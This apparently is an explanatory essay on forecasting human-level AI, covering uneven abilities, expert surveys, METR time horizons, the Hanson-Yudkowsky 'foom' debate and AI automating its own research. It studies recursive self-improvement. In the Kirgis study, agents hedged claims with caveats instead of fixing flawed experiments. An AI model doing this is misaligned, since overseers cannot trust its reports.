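In the independent example, the last ability reaches human level after 14.6 years on average, and the other nine after an average of 3.9 years. Those nine have been at or above human level for an average of nearly 11 years by the time the whole system qualifies as human-level. An ability that kept improving by 10% a year over that period would reach 2.8 times the human level.

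If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them, and may seem "very super-human". AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) makes this point, drawing on an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the invented system from the first section, for example, recall reached 4,800 before the weakest ability passed 100.

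The conclusion depends on some of the same assumptions as the calculation. If all the abilities arrived together, the system would have no head start in any of them. Some abilities also have a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on perfect play. And the system would be only just human-level at its weakest ability, which might limit what it could do with the others.

Forecasters have reason to be careful with the phrase "human-level AI". People often use it to mean a machine about as useful as a colleague, and base predictions about jobs or research on that meaning. AI Impacts warns that these predictions may come true before any machine is technically human-level.

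### A forecast that depends on one breakthrough

Adam Khoja's forecast has nearly this form. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. *A Definition of AGI* defines this score and gives GPT-5 57%. Storage is worth 10% of the score, so a model with full marks on everything else would still need more than half marks on storage to exceed 95%.

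Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, went through the gaps one by one and asked what kind of advance each would need. They distinguished ordinary engineering from a "standard breakthrough", such as OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, and from a change as large as the invention of the transformer. They expected ordinary engineering to close nearly all the gaps:

- **Vision.** On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024, GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, and people average 88.9%. But models did little better than chance when asked whether the events in a video were physically possible.
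- **Working memory.** Models already matched people on text. On a test of remembering how a space is laid out, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7% between the same two models, still below the human average.
- **Invented facts.** GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of the questions on one difficult quiz, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, so at least one company knew how to reduce the problem.
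- **Hearing.** A small company's voice models were ahead of those from the largest developers, which suggested that the large developers had just given audio a low priority.

Continual learning was the one gap that Khoja and Hiscott thought needed a breakthrough, though probably only a standard one. They called it the most uncertain gap.

Nine of the ten abilities have short and fairly predictable waits, so the date depends mainly on the tenth. Khoja's two probabilities imply about a 20% chance per year through the end of 2028, then about 37% per year for the next two years if the threshold still hasn't been reached. He seems to expect a solution to become more likely as companies work on the problem. That's reasonable if researchers are making partial progress, but less reasonable if they are waiting for an idea nobody has had.

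The reasoning behind the forecast has held up fairly well so far. When Khoja and Hiscott wrote, models were still below human level on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which they attributed to poor perception that engineering could fix. A year later the best models scored over 95% on ARC-AGI-2, while people were still clearly better at retaining new skills. But this is weak evidence about 2028, because nobody has shown that continual learning needs only one standard breakthrough.

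### Hanson's survey of subfields

Robin Hanson tried to estimate the distance to human-level AI from past progress. Starting in 2012, he asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the last 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. At a constant rate of progress, an answer of 5% implies 400 years in total, with 380 remaining.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, some of which Hanson added later. This table shows the dates that a few of them imply if progress continues at the same speed.

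| Researcher and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Implied date of human level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction, such as timetabling | Past human level 20 years earlier | 1993 or before |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
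| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | After 3994 |

The answers imply that progress is extremely uneven across the field, and Hanson took the typical reply to mean that human-level AI was centuries away. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median at 2392, 372 years from 2020. That calculation assumes AI reaches human level when the median subfield does. If every subfield has to reach it, the date depends on the slowest one and, based on these researchers' answers, would be thousands of years away.

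The forecast for language was badly wrong. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks's measure in 2025, 68 years before Cardie's implied date. ARC-AGI-2 tests analogical reasoning only on coloured grids, but models that outscore the average person on it have surely come more than 5% of the way to human level. Hanson's survey did place robotic grasping near the bottom, and it is still one of the weakest abilities.

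The main mistake was to assume that progress happens at a constant speed. If a subfield is at 5% of human level and doubles its performance every two years, it will reach human level in under nine years. Of the nine researchers who told Hanson whether progress was speeding up, only four said it was.

AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, and got a median of 36 years from 2020. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their area implied 24 years, while answers from those with at least 20 years implied 142, though there were only eight people in that group. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years' experience, because they had seen more of the history. But most of what they had seen came before neural networks took off, and so far the less experienced researchers' estimates look closer to the truth.

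In the 2016 survey, answers from researchers who described their area as machine learning in general implied 32 years to human level, while answers from those who named a narrower area, such as robotics, implied 44. This makes little sense if general AI needs every subfield, because machine learning as a whole can't reach human level before the parts it needs.

### Single tasks, all tasks and all occupations

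AI Impacts also asks experts directly for dates in its surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, in which researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. The date for essays was probably too late, since by 2023 chatbots wrote them well enough to alarm schools. The 2024 date looks about right for translation between widely spoken languages.

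The same researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. They evidently expected a few tasks to take machines much longer to learn than translation and essay writing. That is reasonable, because the date for doing every task depends on the last one machines learn.

The surveys ask two questions about when machines could do all human work. One asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the earlier dates for occupations.

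| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Both dates keep getting closer, but the 56-year gap in the latest survey is strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2042, they could also do every occupation by then.

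*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date for occupations to the need for companies to deploy the technology, not just invent it. AI Impacts defines full automation by whether such machines "could be built", so the survey didn't ask about deployment, though respondents may have understood the question that way. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey are unsure about the size of the gap and think the different definitions and wording may explain part of it.

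Another possible explanation is that "every task" is abstract, while "all occupations" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers, and then of whichever job seems hardest. The 2016 answers differed in the same direction, with an earlier date for the field as a whole than for its subfields. If this explanation is right, the date for occupations is closer to a forecast of when the last ability will be achieved, and 2042 reflects something more like general progress. But people may exaggerate the difficulty of any job they picture in detail.

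AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pooled the answers to the two questions and suggested a range instead of a single year, with a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is wide mostly because it combines two sets of answers that can't both be right.

The 2024 survey also has a sampling problem. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. The respondents also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

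A different group gave a much earlier date for a narrower question. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 exercise in which participants gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. They chose to take part, so they may have been unusually confident about AI, but as a group they were about right on 2025 benchmark scores.

Forecasters disagree about the speed of progress as well as the definition of AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. His date is later than the 2030 median for AI that can do every cognitive task, even though his definition should give an earlier one because it leaves out the hardest tenth of knowledge-work jobs and all manual work.

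The definition of AGI matters in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed. But 52% thought AGI still needed a fundamental discovery. The poll was small, and the respondents may not have been typical.

### How far apart abilities are

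Surveys record opinions about which abilities will come last, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the differences between abilities. It used a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's first results covered only software and research tasks, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

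In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, competition mathematics and science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months by a different measure. METR found no domain in which progress had stalled.

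A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would take just under two years to reach the level programming had already reached. At Tesla's rate, closing the same gap would take more than nine years. So the last ability to reach the level needed may be the one that improves most slowly, even if another ability has a lower score today.

METR concluded that the date of full automation would probably depend on "the last skills to be automated". But its comparison covers few skills that might be last, and hardly any of the skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US. Benchmarks are also cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on them. The computer-use estimates were especially uncertain because they relied on overall scores rather than results for each task.

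The gaps within a domain can also be wide. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that people took a median of about 112 seconds on some simple computer tasks and succeeded at 73% of them, while the best systems of the time succeeded at a little over 40%. The same generation of AI could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read. METR saw a similar split in programming. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

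Newer models are also harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Both concern mainly software. Longer programming tasks would help measure the strongest ability, but forecasting when the weakest will be good enough requires better tests of care work, management and physical skill.

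### Whether strong abilities can replace weak ones

The calculation assumes that a general AI must match people in every ability, but a person can lack an ability and still have general intelligence. A blind programmer, for example, can work using software that reads the screen aloud. But someone with H.M.'s amnesia would struggle to learn a new job even with a notebook. So we have to ask, for each ability and each kind of work, whether an AI could do the work without that ability.

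Machines can already get around some of their weaknesses. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Poor vision is a minor problem in work that is already text, such as editing contracts. It matters more for a robot that has to detect a pan catching fire, because no one will be there to describe the scene in text.

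A strength can also make up for a weakness without outside help. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining far more positions than he could, even though he was better at some parts of chess. Similarly, an AI with poor judgement about which experiments are promising might do good research by running all of them, if each one takes few enough resources.

How much time substitution saves depends on which abilities it replaces. If a tool replaces two randomly chosen abilities out of the ten, the mean wait falls only from 14.6 years to 13.6, because the other eight must still arrive. If it replaces the two that would have arrived last, the mean wait falls to 7.1 years. If every ability has a substitute that is as likely to arrive as the ability itself, and independent of it, the mean wait halves to 7.3 years.

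Most of the existing substitutes are for perception and calculation. If Khoja is right that continual learning will arrive last, it matters most whether written notes can replace it. Khoja and Hiscott think long inputs only imitate long-term memory and won't be practical over weeks or months. One reason Alexander gives for expecting later dates is that "hackish scratchpads" might not make up for the missing memory.

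Some evidence points the other way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that leading companies are close to letting AI carry out nearly all the practical work of their own AI research, even though their models are still poor at retaining new skills. Programming may depend unusually little on memory, because the code records what earlier sessions did. A nurse, by contrast, has to remember many things about her patients that aren't in the chart.

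Substitution can also be too expensive. A system that rereads a thousand pages of notes before every decision might match an experienced employee but cost more. It then wouldn't count as high-level machine intelligence under the surveys' definition, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

Machines that do worse work than people can still replace them if they charge little enough. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, and asks whether they would count as human-level. They wouldn't on the strict standard, since people would still cut hair better.

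## Whether the last gaps close suddenly or piece by piece

When a system's abilities are uneven, it can be hard to see how close it is to a large jump in performance. Suppose a clinic wants an AI that books appointments from patients' emails. The AI has to understand the request, find a free slot in the doctor's calendar and operate the clinic's old booking software. It gets each of the first two steps right 95% of the time, but the third only 5% of the time. If failures at the three steps are independent, it completes about 4.5% of the bookings (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05).

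Making the first two steps perfect would raise the success rate only to 5%, while improving only the software step, to 90%, would raise it to about 81%. Someone who saw only the 4.5% might think the project had barely begun, when two of the three abilities are nearly finished.

The same improvement would have looked small if it had come earlier. If the first two steps had each worked 20% of the time, raising the software step from 5% to 90% would have added less than 4 percentage points instead of 77. So a sudden jump in performance may come from an ordinary improvement that happened to arrive last, and isn't proof of a big new idea.

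But multiplication alone doesn't make the last ability arrive suddenly. If the software step improves by 5 points a year, the clinic's success rate rises by about 4.5 points a year and takes 17 years to reach 81%.

Progress on a whole task can also speed up when each step improves steadily. A task with ten steps succeeds 11% of the time if each step is 80% reliable, 35% of the time at 90%, and 90% of the time at 99%. All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time, but at 90% per digit it succeeds 59% of the time. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models improved smoothly when the scoring gave partial credit.

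### Bostrom's hidden threshold

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a different way for progress to stay hidden. He imagined an AI with one part that uses specialised techniques and another that reasons generally. As long as the general part's solutions are worse, improving it adds nothing to the system's performance. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which people score 100:

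| Year | Specialised part | General part | Whole system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 61 | 30 | 61 |
| 2 | 62 | 50 | 62 |
| 3 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 64 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 65 | 110 | 110 |

For two years the system gains a point a year and looks stuck. By the fourth year it is gaining 20 points a year, although its developers are working no harder.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 discussion from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that this system performs as well as the better of its two parts. In the clinic, by contrast, the weakest ability limits overall performance. Translation resembles Bostrom's case. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 translated far worse than dedicated programs, so anyone using the best available translator would have gained nothing from it. Within a few years, its successors rivalled those programs in widely spoken languages.

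*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) calls Bostrom's argument circular because the argument assumes, without giving a reason, that the crucial part can improve very quickly. The table makes the same unsupported assumption. If the general part gained 2 points a year instead of 20, it would take 50 years to catch up with the specialised part, and the system would then improve by only 2 points a year.

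The objection is right about speed, but Bostrom's example still shows how a forecaster could mistake fast progress for slow progress. The reading-group comment interprets it the same way. Testing the general part separately would prevent this mistake. In year 2, such a test would show that the general part had gone from 10 to 50, while the whole system had gained only 2 points.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

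Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about sudden progress on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchanges. Their main question was whether a single AI could improve quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky's case relied heavily on AI improving itself, but the two also disagreed about what broad ability consists of.

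Hanson thought intelligence consists mostly of a vast amount of knowledge and many specialised parts. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even a visit to the future would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

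He gave more general reasons in *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the 2011 debate. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers told him that supposedly new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people use old methods more vigorously. He therefore expected gradual progress, shared among many companies.

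Yudkowsky put much more weight on architecture, the basic design of a thinking system rather than the knowledge it contains. He thought that about ten insights might separate the AI of the time from human level, and perhaps only one or two important ones. He took the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests as a hint that design improvements could raise many abilities together. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours but who can't do science.

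Hanson replied that scores could correlate because abilities help one another, or because of some general feature of brain chemistry. The first explanation is close to the mutualism theory of human intelligence. He attributed humanity's lead over chimpanzees to culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. Language let people pass on discoveries precisely, and the discoveries accumulated.

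The chimpanzee comparison can fit both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. A small change in the brain may have made language possible, and people may then have needed tens of thousands of years to accumulate the knowledge that made them powerful. If so, one change in design mattered enormously, as Yudkowsky argues, but most of the resulting ability came from slowly accumulated knowledge, as Hanson argues.

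### AlphaGo Zero and the size of innovations

AlphaGo Zero revived the argument in 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted it as evidence for his side. Its developers had merged two neural networks into one and dropped centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the resulting program was stronger. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without any program improving its own design. He argued that one laboratory shouldn't have been able to do this with such a simple system if ability depended on many special components from many companies.

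Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was just one more in a long line of simple, powerful tools. Computers have been superhuman at sorting for decades, and many kinds of programs use it, but nobody thinks it brought us close to AGI. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools. He had always accepted that a narrow system might improve quickly.

In a later post, Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a single large earthquake, which shouldn't much change our estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. He thought two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky had complained on Sam Harris's podcast that nothing short of the end of the world seemed likely to change Hanson's mind, so Hanson proposed a test.

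The test uses citations. If machine learning advances in unusually big lumps, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. In most fields, once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the results follow nearly the same curve. It is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the citation counts follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of that bell curve determines how much the biggest papers matter:

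| Standard deviation (natural logarithms) | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Share of the other 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.14, about the figure for citations | 12% | 44% | 56% |
| 2, an invented lumpier field | 37% | 76% | 24% |

If the value of innovations is distributed as in the first row, Hanson is right that smaller innovations supply most of the value, although the top tenth still supply a lot. In the lumpier field, most progress would depend on a few advances, and a forecaster who had watched the field during a quiet period could be badly wrong about what came next.

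Hanson expected machine learning to look like other fields, but he didn't collect the data. He also noted that citations might reflect how a paper ranks within its field instead of how big an advance it is. Every field would then look equally lumpy, even if some were lumpier than others. He thought this unlikely, but suggested checking the value of patents too.

In the clinic, the size of the jump depended on which abilities were already in place. A modest paper can therefore lead to a bigger immediate jump in performance than a famous one. We could learn something from citation data about how unequal ideas are, but much less about how suddenly abilities will improve.

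Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in the comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, looked at the history of technology and found that a worse version usually comes before a good one. Even when an invention needs a key insight, people have generally had the insight for a long time, or have used a weak form of it and improved it gradually.

His best counterexample was nuclear weapons. The steps towards the first atomic bomb added nothing to the size of the explosion anyone could produce until 1945, when the finished device released as much energy as roughly 20,000 tonnes of TNT. But that jump happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction doesn't work at all below a certain size. To expect a similar jump in AI, we'd want a comparable reason why a half-working version of the missing ability would be useless.

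### How their predictions turned out

Both men had to explain how language models fit their views. Yudkowsky later said that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued, because systems that generalise needed surprisingly little architectural complexity. He also admitted he was surprised by how much they improved with more computing power alone, without redesigning themselves. He therefore found it more plausible that AI might spend some time near human level before any runaway self-improvement ("foom").

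Attempts to score the debate have produced different winners, partly because neither man stated many of his predictions precisely. On the clearest points, the record looks like this:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Will progress depend on much more computing power? | Yes | Much less than on better algorithms | Favours Hanson |
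| Will AI designs converge, so that developers can share improvements? | Yes | Probably not | Favours Hanson |
| Will AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Yes | Good design can replace much of it | Mixed |

The evidence on computing power counts especially strongly against Yudkowsky. He guessed in the debate that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and maybe on one from 1996. Training the leading models now takes enormous data centres. Most developers also use some version of the transformer, so an improvement found by one company is often useful to its competitors.

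The last row is mixed because AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If language models are a better guide to general AI than Go programs, which seems likely, the evidence in that row favors Hanson's view.

Hanson did much worse on Cyc. He had endorsed the view that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until machines had enough to read and learn for themselves. Language models learned to read without a hand-built database. Human knowledge did matter a great deal, as he expected, but a simple learning method could absorb it.

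### Parts, insights and speed

The debate is hard to judge partly because it combines three separate questions: how many parts intelligence has, how many insights we still need, and how quickly performance will rise.

Some experts changed their minds about how many separate systems AI would consist of. *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander's review of Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, presents a future of separate AI services as the natural one, because Google Translate and AlphaGo were different programs and there seemed to be no reason to write one that did both jobs. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models showed that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He added that developers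 still adapt these models to particular jobs, and that starting from a general model makes this easier.

One design has so far supported a wide range of abilities. That favours Yudkowsky's side, but we can infer little from it about speed. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT didn't appear until late 2022. In between, developers made fairly steady progress from that single insight by scaling up the design, improving the data and learning how to train models to follow instructions.

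But a system with many separate parts can improve suddenly. The clinic's AI could consist of three unrelated programs written by different companies, and its success rate would still jump to 81% if someone fixed the last one. So a forecaster who believes intelligence is modular can't conclude from this that general AI will arrive gradually.

Sudden gains don't necessarily give one company a lasting lead. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that decide how far a leader gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can copy one another and use the same standards. A big insight that leaks within months could raise everyone's performance at nearly the same time.

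### Reasoning models

The best recent example of a sudden gain is reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, four months after releasing GPT-4o. By OpenAI's own figures, o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 12% for GPT-4o.

A new training method explains most of that rise. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided good evidence for this in January 2025, when it published a similar approach. It trained one of its existing language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. During that training, the model's success rate on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The gain can't have come from a bigger network or more initial training on internet text, because the starting model was the same throughout.

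The method wasn't enough by itself, though. When DeepSeek applied it to a smaller model, the AIME success rate reached only 47%. The larger model had presumably learned more of the necessary mathematics before reinforcement learning began. This looks like the case of the clinic's AI, where one improvement has a large effect because the other abilities are already good.

Training models to reason also had weaker predecessors, as Christiano's rule would predict. In 2022, Google researchers found that showing a large model a few examples with the steps written out raised its score on school arithmetic problems from 18% to 57%. Reinforcement learning was already decades old. Someone following this research closely in 2023 could have guessed that training models to reason might work, even if test scores in competition mathematics gave little sign that it would.

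This case partly supports both sides of the old debate. One method raised scores in mathematics, programming and science within a few months, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But it worked because of years of accumulated computing power and human text, and a competitor published its own version four months later, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

### Other rapid rises

Engineering seems to explain more of the progress in using a computer. In OSWorld, a test released in April 2024, a model carries out everyday tasks in ordinary programs by clicking and typing. At release, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. The leading score rose to 42% by mid-2025 and 61% that September, with smaller gains along the way. The rise seems to have come from a series of better models, more practice on computer tasks and better software for controlling the screen.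 Reasoning methods probably helped too, but no single published advance accounts for the rise. Anyone who tracked the scores could have seen human-level performance approaching.

The leap on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, from under 1% to over 60% in six months, is harder to explain. Those scores all come from the standard harness, so the rise must come from better models rather than better memory settings. Outsiders can't tell whether the models improved because of a new training method or just more practice on a wider variety of games, because companies haven't disclosed enough about the training.

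These leaps on individual tests are compatible with the steady progress that Mertens and colleagues found across thousands of work tasks. If 100 abilities each jump from 0 to 100 overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years, their average will rise by about 10 points a year. Hanson argues that one invention can transform a company's product, but a nation's output grows much more smoothly because it combines the work of many companies. He thinks progress toward AGI will be similarly smooth, since AGI needs to be good at such a wide range of tasks.

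That is a good reason to expect broad averages to keep rising smoothly, but it gives less reason to expect the last gap to close smoothly, because when only one ability is missing there is nothing left to average it with.

Forecasters should measure the missing ability directly. If the last gap is continual learning, for example, they should track how much a model retains from one week to the next. Weak methods for continual learning already exist, which is evidence against it appearing without warning. But if a model keeps only 90% of its new skills each week, after 20 weeks it will have 12% of what it learned in the first week, and an employer would probably consider it useless for a job that takes months to learn. At 99% a week, it would still have 82%. Researchers might take several years to get from 90% to 99% in small, measurable steps, while employers saw little benefit until near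 the end.

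## Whether an uneven system could produce the general breakthrough itself

An AI that can't learn continually might still help to solve continual learning. Suppose a system forgets everything between conversations but is excellent at AI research. It could run thousands of experiments on memory, keep the results in files, and eventually design a successor that retains what it learns from one conversation to the next.

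The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument of this kind in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good's machine was better than people at every intellectual activity. The version that matters for an uneven system assumes much less:

1. AI research uses only some human abilities.
2. Machines will reach human level in those abilities before they reach it in all of them.
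3. They will then make AI research much faster.
4. Faster research will supply the abilities that machines still lack.

If all four steps hold, the date of general AI depends mainly on when machines gain the research abilities, and much less on when they gain the hardest ability on the list. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner asks in what order abilities will arrive. Her question also applies within research, because a machine might master programming years before it can choose a good research question.

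The order in which abilities arrive strongly affects the date. In the earlier example, ten missing abilities each have a mean wait of five years, and the last arrives after 14.6 years on average. Suppose research needs four of the ten, and machines with those four supply the rest within a year. The four take 10.4 years on average to arrive, so the total is about 11.4. If those four have a mean wait of two years each instead, the total falls to about 5.2.

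### How well machines do each part of research

AI is strongest at writing code, largely because a computer can check the result. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

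Reproducing a paper is much easier than deciding what to study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt and how to detect that new data no longer resembles the data a model was designed for.

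The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for experiments. They did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, although 9 out of 11 of the team's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Even so, the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

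The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in 14 hours based on small tests, then argued that nobody could build the kind of detector it had been looking for. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

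Each agent could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

| Part of research | How AI agents did in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Writing code | Strong, with some failures at complex debugging |
| Running experiments | Able to do the engineering, but poor at planning time and money |
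| Choosing what to try | Good first ideas, but poor at starting again when they failed |
| Judging results | Able to find many faults, but poor at deciding which ones mattered |

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that their core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same problems. Sol also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models may do better, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do AI research.

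Anthropic's results on judgement are more favourable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared research decisions made by Claude with those made by people, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. These results and the less favourable ones could both be right, since a model might be good at choosing the next step and still fail to notice, three days later, that the project needs a different approach.

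### What the companies have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

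IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal messages and documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

An obvious weakness of the index is that Anthropic had Claude grade its own contribution. A judge that was always too generous would probably have inflated the February figure too, so the rise is harder to dismiss than the level. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as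 long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

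OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every category had grown since January, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found, though it doesn't show that the agents would plan badly. Researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves, and a good plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

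Neither company's figures show how much faster AI research has become. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. However, people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and question framing.

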